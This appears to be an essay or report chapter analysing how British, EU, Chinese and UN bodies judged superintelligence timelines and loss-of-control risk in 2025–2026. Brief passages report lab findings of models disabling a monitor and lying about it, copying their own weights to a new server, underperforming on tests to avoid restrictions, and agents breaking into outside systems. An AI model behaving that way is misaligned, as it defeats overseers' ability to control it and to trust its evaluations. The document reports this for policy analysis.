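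A country with a large industrial base might manage that, but al-Qaeda, Markham's other example, almost certainly could not and would be more likely to steal a finished model. But his argument gets stronger with time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer chips, so a treaty that is enforceable in 2026 may not be enforceable in 2036.

The Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium for a different reason. He said that intelligence is only one factor in human decisions and that wisdom and love matter more. He doubted that anyone could write these into an algorithm. Even if he is wrong about that, his distinction is a good answer to the assumption that a more intelligent machine will also have better aims.

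Baroness Lloyd answered for the government by listing its activities. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and companies were using the results to strengthen their safeguards. A £15 million fund supported research on keeping AI under human control. Britain was also coordinating a network of ten countries that study how to evaluate advanced AI.

She closed by arguing that leadership in developing and using AI would "keep us safest of all", because it matters who builds the models. This is a modest version of the American argument for being first, but it is harder to make in Britain, since Leong had admitted three weeks earlier that US companies were the main providers of frontier models. The government planned to secure access to those models through agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, while investing about £500 million in British start-ups.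 These measures may give Britain influence, but they do not amount to building the models itself.

### Confusion about dates

On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked what assessment the government had made of when superintelligence would arrive. Leong described the opinions of "some experts" but did not give a government assessment (Hansard, 2026).

On 8 January Leong had said that some experts thought AGI, which is roughly human-level AI, could come by 2030. He now gave the same year for AI that exceeds human capabilities. Experts may hold both opinions if they expect one stage to follow the other within months, or the briefing note may have been carelessly written.

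The exchange became more confused. Berger thanked the minister for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" in the next couple of years, although he had said only that some experts thought it possible by 2030. A few minutes later Lord Ranger, a Conservative, equated AGI with the singularity and said that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if ever. Leong corrected neither of them. A listener could have heard dates from 2028 to 2045 for what sounded like the same event.

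Markham then asked whether the country's best minds were preparing their own forecast so that ministers could plan. Leong replied with figures for spending on AI projects and start-ups. A forecast with stated probabilities would have shown peers which warnings the government believed.

He was also vague about testing. In January he said the Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. In February he said it had carried out more than 30 tests in the last couple of months. The second claim implies a much faster pace of testing, but the similar figures suggest that he was describing the same work.

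On 20 February the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received a related written question about how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan wrote on 5 March that models might behave in unforeseen ways, and that many experts took seriously the possibility that this could lead to a loss of control. Without a common definition, departments could count incidents differently and prepare for different emergencies. For example, the science department might mean a machine that resists shutdown, while the Home Office might mean any program that behaves unexpectedly.

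### Reasons to wait

Ministers had a better case for caution than their answers suggested. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, gave part of that case on 8 January, saying that governments, companies and researchers all used "AGI" to mean different things. He thought regulation would always lag behind until they agreed on a definition. Defining the term is a greater problem for a ban on superintelligence, because a company's lawyers would have to decide whether a planned system was illegal before anybody had built it, and a court would have to be able to check their answer.

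Britain also has limited power over the AI companies. A British ban would mainly affect Google DeepMind in London, which could move its work abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic continued theirs in California. Voluntary testing did give British officials early access to American models. Leong said that a government without a shared scientific understanding of AI could end up "overcorrecting against innovation" or reacting too weakly.

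Critics replied that waiting also had drawbacks. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative who wanted growth as much as safety, complained that companies had to prepare for heavy rules that never appeared, and that this did not encourage investment. Baroness Browning recalled that Parliament had learned about the harms of the internet "far too late".

Several peers wanted a commission like Mary Warnock's inquiry into human embryology. Witnesses had also recommended one to MPs in 2016 and to a Lords committee in 2018. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, particularly admired Warnock's proposal to limit research on human embryos to 14 days, made when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days. Warnock had settled what researchers ought to do before they were able to do it, and her rule has lasted forty years. Harding thought the AI Security Institute, by contrast, asked only what models can do.

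Warnock's inquiry began in 1982 and reported in 1984, but Parliament did not put its 14-day limit on embryo research into law until 1990. An AI commission that started in 2026 and moved at the same pace would produce a statute in 2034, well after Fairfax's window had closed. AI also lacks a line as clear as 14 days, although a limit on computing power or on self-copying might serve.

On balance, the uncertainty justified the government's refusal to predict when superintelligence would arrive or to ban something nobody could define. But it was not a good reason to leave the Institute without legal powers, because the right to inspect a model is useful whether superintelligence is five or fifty years away.

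### Pressure in the autumn

Events soon supported the critics' point. After the summer's break-ins, a Commons committee asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and what companies had to report after such an incident. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, which the voluntary system allowed it to do.

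LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* described how Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, then raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, and Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safer. Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. On the same day, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and wrote that his company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

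Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development" of superintelligence, stressing that he did not want to ban innovation. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute worked closely with companies, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before. It agreed that no country could handle the risks alone but did not commit to a treaty.

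The government's own update on AI, which it had published on 7 September, listed no bill on frontier models. Official and semi-official bodies then moved ahead of it:

- On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both chambers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Leong had told the Lords in January that one bill would struggle to cover everything.
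- On 23 September the Alan Turing Institute saw a "realistic possibility" of superintelligent systems within five years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a chance slightly below even.
- On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps and proposed a regulator.

None of these bodies can bind ministers. The Turing Institute is a charity that depends heavily on public money, and its judgement is expert advice. Still, it gave its own view about timing, which the government had avoided doing in February, when Leong passed on the views of unnamed experts. By convention, the government replies to a Commons committee within about two months.

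### Burnham and the Liaison Committee

The prime minister gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees, on 30 November. He brought a four-page letter, dated the day before, from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. His office released the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that afternoon.

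Burnham read out the main conclusion of the directors, who "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if nothing changes. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted two of their reasons. The first was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The second was that existing safety techniques had significant limitations, and there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

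The directors called this a belief, admitted high uncertainty, and wrote "could" rather than "will". They were most confident that nobody can currently show that today's safety methods will work on future systems, a problem that remains even if self-improvement turns out to be slow.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gave some of the measurements behind the concern. The Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster.

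A change from eight months to five sounds small but compounds quickly:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |

This also shows how oversight can fall behind even if no AI system tries to escape human control. If the Institute takes five months to design, run and publish a test, the newest models by then can handle tasks twice as long as the tested models could. However, the figures cover only hacking, where a program can check immediately whether an attempt has worked. AI may well improve more slowly at work whose results take longer to judge, including parts of AI research.

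Burnham was less guarded than his advisers. In the 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", meaning the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. He left the directors' phrase "highly uncertain" out of that sentence, but he quoted it to the committee and told MPs that he did not want to be alarmist and that the outlook was not "all doom".

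He also connected the warning to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of that rise may be due to victims learning to look for signs of AI. In these attacks people were using AI to do harm, which is serious but is not evidence that AI is escaping human control.

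Burnham wanted the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four principles in what he called a Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

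Governments could write the second and third principles into law next year. The first requires solving a research problem, and the Institute had just told Burnham that nobody had reliably solved it for more capable systems. Countries can't solve it by agreement. They could agree to ban building such systems until someone has solved it, but that would be close to the moratorium Lloyd had declined to propose in January, and Burnham did not call for one.

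He offered the Institute's expertise to other countries, promised that it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. The budget had added £500 million to test frontier models, fund AI-powered defences against cyberattacks, and protect schools, hospitals and councils. Companies were again asked to be transparent and to let the Institute evaluate their models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there.

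The G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, by then it will be about five times what it was when he spoke.

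## The European Union, China and international bodies in 2025 and 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, whose directors warned Burnham in November 2026 that AI might outpace human control, also helps to run an international review of the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treated loss of control as a risk of unknown likelihood and described four ways AI might develop by 2030. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was far more definite in May 2025, when she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026.

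### Who stands behind the Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the series, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, chairs a writing team of more than thirty people. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change.

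According to its unusually broad disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, of any individual writer, or even of Bengio, who takes ultimate responsibility for it. It is therefore a commissioned study with many sponsors. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords praising it, but this did not make its findings British or Indian policy.

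Under this arrangement, governments cannot delete passages they find awkward, but they don't have to defend them either. Australia, Canada, China and Japan all nominated advisers. The United States, where companies build most of the leading systems, is not listed as having nominated any.

The senior advisers Bengio consulted had held very different views on superintelligence, and not all of them appeared to believe in it. Nick Jennings had told British MPs in 2016 that general AI was an extremely long way off. Marietje Schaake, then a member of the European Parliament, had tried to delete the Parliament's sentence about AI surpassing people. Stuart Russell, who had briefed the JASON panel on the prospects for general intelligence, has long worried about losing control of it.

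### Four paths to 2030

The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD. Bengio's team considered all four plausible.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs much help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
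| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on a computer, but is poor at learning new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer under general direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and works towards broad goals alone | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

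The last scenario amounts to AGI, and in some respects goes beyond it, but machines still mostly lag behind people at physical work. The scenarios stop at 2030, and superintelligence could follow after that. The historical parallels help readers picture each path, but they are not evidence for any of them, since nobody knows in advance whether AI progress will resemble progress in aircraft or DNA sequencing.

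Existing trends give a rough idea of what the third path would require. At the end of 2025, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person half an hour about 80 per cent of the time, and the length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months. A working month of 160 hours is 320 times as long, which is about 8.3 doublings (log₂ 320). At seven months each, these would take until autumn 2030. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a doubling time of four to seven months. At four months, the doublings would take until autumn 2028.

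However, failing a fifth of assignments would be unacceptable in most jobs, and the test tasks are tidier than real work. The trend could therefore continue unchanged while AI in most offices remained closer to the second scenario.

The fourth path depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record of prediction. The forecasters' estimate was still only 18 per cent assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

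This low figure is a useful check on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Even an excellent machine researcher may have to wait weeks for an experiment to show whether its idea works. But a tripling of the pace would be dramatic for most governments, even if it never became an explosion.

Hobbs and colleagues wrote that the scenarios should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. They also thanked Bengio and several of his writers for their help, so the two documents' agreement about the range of futures is closer to a single judgement than to two independent ones.

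### Three conditions for losing control

Bengio's team used a demanding definition of loss of control. One or more AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions have to hold:

1. AI develops the abilities it would need to undermine human control.
2. It has a tendency to use those abilities in that way, because somebody directs it to or because its training gave it aims that nobody intended.
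3. People deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so.

If a is the chance of the first condition, b the chance of the second given the first, and c the chance of the third given both, the chance of losing control is

P = a × b × c.

To use invented figures, an optimist might put the probabilities of these three conditions at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and a pessimist at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplied together, the optimist's figures give 0.6 per cent and the pessimist's give 24 per cent. The results differ by a factor of forty, although the two differ by at most a factor of five on any one condition. This may partly explain why some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss the scenario. Bengio and colleagues traced the disagreement to the same three conditions and did not try to average the experts' views into a single estimate.

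Governments can do most about the third condition. They can limit what an AI system is allowed to do in a power grid or a cloud-computing centre without first working out how intelligent it will become. Some useful systems will do less as a result.

The evidence on the first two conditions comes mainly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In another experiment, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server. But agents in 2025 lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Bengio's team concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control.

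They also reported that models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that in some experiments models scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their use. These findings weaken the earlier reassurance, because a low score on a test of a dangerous ability may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has it but did not show it.

The team used evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the break-ins of summer 2026, in which AI agents under test got into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins don't meet the team's definition, because the companies could still stop their agents, but they show that agents can cause trouble outside the laboratory well before anyone permanently loses control of them.

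### Von der Leyen's forecast

In a budget speech in May 2025, von der Leyen said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected it "already next year". Because she was speaking as head of the EU's executive, her statement has far more official weight than the Safety Report, but it appears to have been based on much less evidence.

The Commission disclosed its sources only after a lengthy process. According to an open letter reproduced by the blogger peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. This is her critics' account of the disclosure, and the Commission may have had other grounds.

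The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter on 10 November 2025 with 73 signatures, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists called the executives' claims marketing. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that they asked von der Leyen to retract her statement and seek impartial evidence. The council also objected that unverified claims were shaping her views on investment and regulation, and feared they were helping inflate a speculative bubble, according to The National (2025).

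The scientists were right about the method. All three men lead companies that earn more if governments expect much more powerful AI, so a public body should check their claims against those of people with no financial stake.

Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning has held up better than its sourcing. The leading score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026, which is evidence that AI was approaching human reasoning, at least in mathematics. The report for the United Nations that gave these scores also noted that AI remained weak at complex projects and unreliable about facts. Because "approach" is vague, both von der Leyen and her critics can claim to have been right.

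Von der Leyen's move from 2050 to 2026 is also a smaller change than it sounds. The expert surveys that British MPs heard about in 2016 gave dates close to 2050, but for machines that equal people at nearly everything. If von der Leyen had such surveys in mind, her first date was for those machines and her second was for machines that come close to people at reasoning, which should arrive earlier even if nobody's expectations have changed.

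### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reported that the Chinese government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) attributed it to China's most influential AI standards body and called it a roadmap for standards. The framework therefore has more official backing than a commissioned study, but it is not a law.

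China Daily reported that China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework does not rule out AI becoming self-aware in the future and trying to break free of human control. The first edition, from 2024, had already mentioned that possibility as an extreme case among AI's indirect effects on society. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described that edition as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles. The new edition grades risks by level and adds ways to update the countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about loss of control and about people abusing AI models that anyone can download.

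A system can resist being switched off without having any experience of itself, so whether it is self-aware is beside the point. Bengio's team avoided the question by defining the dangerous abilities only by what a system does. They used the term "situational awareness" for a system's ability to use information about itself and its surroundings, for example to work out that it is being tested. Researchers can measure this ability, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness.

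Saying that something cannot be ruled out is also a weak claim, because it fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in three. The willingness of Chinese officials to publish the warning is more interesting. American advocates of a race to AGI have often assumed that China will hurry towards it whatever the United States does. The framework is some evidence that people close to the Chinese government share the worry about control, although it does not show that they would slow down, since they might fear coming second even more.

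### The dialogue with Washington

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. In its statement the next day, China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though it said it valued Washington's use of the other term.

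Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the American name for the talks is not evidence that the two governments plan to discuss machines more intelligent than people. China's name describes the likely agenda more accurately.

The incident channel may be the more valuable part, because it addresses a problem that already exists, whatever happens with superintelligence. If an AI agent under test in California broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for an American attack. They would need a quick way to learn that it was not, and some reason to believe what they were told.

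The two countries also matter more than any larger group. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. An agreement between them would cover 90 per cent of that capacity. Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement could achieve little if either refused to join.

### The former presidents' panel

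In May 2025 a panel of experts published a report on AGI with a title addressed to the UN General Assembly. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of former Assembly presidents, had convened the panel, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compared the council to Britain's House of Lords, although the Lords can amend bills and the former presidents have no vote in the Assembly.

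NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nonetheless presented the report as a warning from the United Nations. People made the same mistake when they treated Vinge's talk as a NASA forecast. The panel gave expert advice to a group of retired officials, and the UN's member states had not agreed to any of it.

The panel defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks, according to UNCPGA (2025). Its members acknowledged disagreement about the date but agreed, according to slides from The Millennium Project, that AGI "might well be developed within 5 Years". Someone who puts the chance at 30 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent could both accept that wording.

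The slides cited enormous investment and scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers use more data and computing power. These patterns are real, but they predict a model's average performance much better than the timing of particular abilities, which researchers still cannot predict reliably, according to Bengio's team. The slides also quoted Amodei and Altman, so part of the criticism that scientists later made of von der Leyen's forecast applies to them too.

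*Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a short review prepared for the same council a year later, separates narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and divides AGI into three stages. These distinctions help officials because a government that waits for "AGI" could otherwise argue for years about whether it has arrived.

### The UN's scientific panel

The scientific panel is more closely tied to the United Nations, because the General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025. The Assembly later approved its forty members by a large majority over strong American objections, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Two members are from the United States and two from China, but all forty serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

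The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel's mandate allows it to inform policy but not to recommend particular policies. The members said that they broadly agreed on the report, that none of them was expected to endorse every point, and that it does not represent the UN's views.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further at the launch, saying that "we can no longer say we did not know" and telling governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). His urgency is understandable, but the panel had also described much that is still unknown, including how groups of AI agents will behave together.

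The panel mentioned superintelligence in its introduction as one of several terms people have used for AI. It was much bolder about recursive self-improvement, writing that the field is advancing towards agents that work in networks "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". It did not hedge this claim, but gave no date for it.

It cited reports that AI developers use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and explained that this creates a feedback loop which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. The loop is real, but writing code is only part of AI research. Suppose that coding takes 40 per cent of a team's time and AI removes three-quarters of that work. The team then needs 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7 of the original time, so it works about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly and without errors, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast. For a much larger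 speed-up, AI would also have to choose the experiments, run them and understand the results.

On a test of research engineering, AI agents outperformed human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did less well at tasks of eight hours. The panel warned that models had improved since then, so the results show the minimum that AI can do.

On control, the panel sounds more alarmed than the Safety Report that Bengio had overseen five months earlier. The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly as people give them more freedom, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. Part of the difference is in the wording, since a company could lose control of one agent and regain it the next day, which would fall far short of the Safety Report's definition of losing control.

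The two reports are also not fully independent. Besides Bengio, two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) emphasised that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, but the same is true of most technologies. The panel's stronger point was that there is growing evidence of AI agents already violating their instructions, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

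The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

On 23 September 2026, industry executives Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI. The opinions they gave were not findings of the council.

### Established, possible and unknown

| Source | Treated as established | Treated as possible | Left unknown |
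|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, with the OECD scenarios | Current systems cannot cause a lasting loss of control, but the relevant abilities are improving | Anything from a plateau to AI that surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030 | How likely loss of control is, and how much AI will speed up AI research |
| Von der Leyen's speech | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | Not discussed in the forecast | Not discussed in the forecast |
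| China's framework | AI is already increasing the use of electricity, land and water | AI becomes self-aware and tries to escape human control | Whether this will ever happen |
| Former presidents' panel | Investment in AI is enormous | AGI within five years | The date |
| UN scientific panel | Agents sometimes violate instructions, and oversight is inadequate | Faster progress through AI research by AI, and catastrophic harm | How groups of agents will behave |

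Only von der Leyen presented a forecast about human-level reasoning as close to fact. The others presented their most serious claims as possibilities. A finance ministry has almost no reason to spend money on an outcome that "cannot be ruled out" and a strong reason to spend on one that "might well" happen within five years, though neither phrase indicates how much to spend.

Bengio's team advised policymakers to plan for several scenarios instead of betting on one. This is sensible, but different scenarios require different preparations. A government that has rushed to build data centres may be left with expensive buildings it has little use for if progress stalls, and may regret not spending the money on inspectors if progress accelerates.

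## How official bodies reach their judgements

In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute reported a "broad consensus regarding the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk", according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. Less than three weeks later, The Korea Times' editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) called grim scenarios "far from an expert consensus". Both claims can be true, because experts may agree that catastrophe is possible without agreeing that it is likely.

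Officials assessing superintelligence have no past cases to study, so they rely on expert opinion, hypothetical scenarios and tests of current AI systems. Readers often draw broader conclusions from each of these than it supports.

### Expert consensus

Expert consensus is most informative when experts can check the facts. The House of Lords Library told peers that experts agree current AI systems cannot undermine human control. Researchers have tested those systems, so this agreement reflects findings as well as opinions. *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons (Rough, 2026), described continuing debates about whether superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could control it.

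Agreement also counts for less when experts learn from one another. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r, their average opinion is about as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With r = 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Nobody knows r for AI researchers, but they read the same papers and many of them work for the same few companies.

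Official bodies overlap in a similar way. RAND and the Turing Institute have both published their own assessments, and both are also listed among the civil-society reviewers of the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Outside review improves a document, but it makes later agreement between the reviewer and the document weaker evidence that they are right.

A group can also agree on what to study without agreeing on the answer. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a priority. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible could endorse that priority as readily as someone who thinks it is grave, since both would like better evidence.

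British ministers have said that "some experts" expect superhuman AI by 2030. That would be true if only three experts expected it, so it is of little use to planners. In 2016, a White House committee made a stronger claim, agreeing with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, but it did not count how many experts disagreed.

### Surveys and their definitions

AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys published AI researchers about when machines will reach various levels of ability. In its 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2116.

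Respondents put the two events 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the second event should therefore follow the first fairly soon. They may have pictured different obstacles when they thought about whole jobs, or the wording may have pushed them towards a different answer. Either way, the date an official uses depends on which of the two questions the official picks.

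The dates are also unstable. The 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, only a year later. A newer AI Impacts result, published in 2026, has a median of 2042.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast for AGI was 2050. The two medians are not directly comparable, although they appear to be eight years apart.

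To meet the Institute's demanding standard for AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when it would first exist. A system could therefore perform this well in a laboratory years before the forecast event if its owner kept it private or it cost too much to run.

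On the other hand, AI Impacts asked in 2023 about every possible task, including physical ones, so the event it describes should come later. The difference in definitions therefore can't explain the whole gap between the surveys. The respondents also differ, since AI Impacts asks people who publish AI research, while the Institute's panel also includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

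The most important difference is a condition. The median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that the event would happen before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if it does. The panel's medians can be converted into rough unconditional figures by multiplying them by 0.8:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Rough unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
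| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent only in about 2057. This date is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But a minister who reads "experts expect AGI by 2050" will probably think the chance is 50 per cent by that year, when the panel's figures imply closer to 40 per cent.

The choice of respondents affects the forecast even when the question is the same. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

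People can soon check short-range answers like these. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours at that level of reliability, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Models had made most of the year's expected progress before the survey closed. If the length doubles every seven months, as it did before 2026, it will grow from 1.5 hours to 8 in about 17 months, by autumn 2027.

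The experts' median forecast of 2030 therefore implied that progress would slow. That may still prove right, but officials should be wary of treating cautious expert forecasts as a safe upper limit on the speed of progress.

None of these dates is for an intelligence explosion, although AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how likely the argument for one was to be broadly correct. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040. On average, experts gave an 11 per cent chance that AI would rank with the rise of humans, the top level on the scale. They thought it most likely to rank with electricity.

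### Interviews and testimony

An interviewer can ask experts why they hold a view, which a questionnaire rarely does well. The answer may reveal an assumption that officials can examine, or an unpublished fact about a company. Interviews are a poor way to find out how common a view is, because a committee that hears one optimist and one pessimist gets the same evidence whether the profession is evenly divided or split nine to one.

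An official body's judgement depends heavily on which witnesses it invites. The Joint Committee on Human Rights introduced one session by quoting Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself ever faster and supersede people, then welcomed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written a book on artificial superintelligence. Yampolskiy was a reasonable choice because he has published widely on AI safety. But the chair took Hawking's prediction as the starting point and asked what it would mean for the human race, a question that a witness can answer without having to defend the prediction.

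A politician can also consult too narrow a group, as Ursula von der Leyen did when she took her forecast of human-like reasoning from three chief executives. A transcript gives the public some protection that private briefings don't, because readers can see who spoke and what the members failed to ask.

### Putting numbers to words

Officials have to put expert judgements into words, and people interpret words such as "possible" very differently. British and American intelligence analysts therefore use probability yardsticks, which are tables that match phrases to numerical ranges. The British one comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, and the American one from Intelligence Community Directive 203.

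| British phrase | Probability | American phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
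| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British table leaves gaps between its ranges, while the American ranges meet. The British term "realistic possibility" has no American counterpart, and its meaning has changed. An older yardstick in British military doctrine used it for probabilities of 25 to 50 per cent.

NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* quotes the Turing Institute as writing that there is "a realistic possibility" of superintelligent systems emerging in the next five years.

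If the yardstick applies, the Institute gave superintelligence a 40 to 50 per cent chance by September 2031. With a constant yearly chance p, the chance over five years is 1 − (1 − p)^5, so p would be between about 10 and 13 per cent. The Institute's estimate is far higher than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose figures imply about 20 per cent by 2039 for an event that sounds no harder to achieve.

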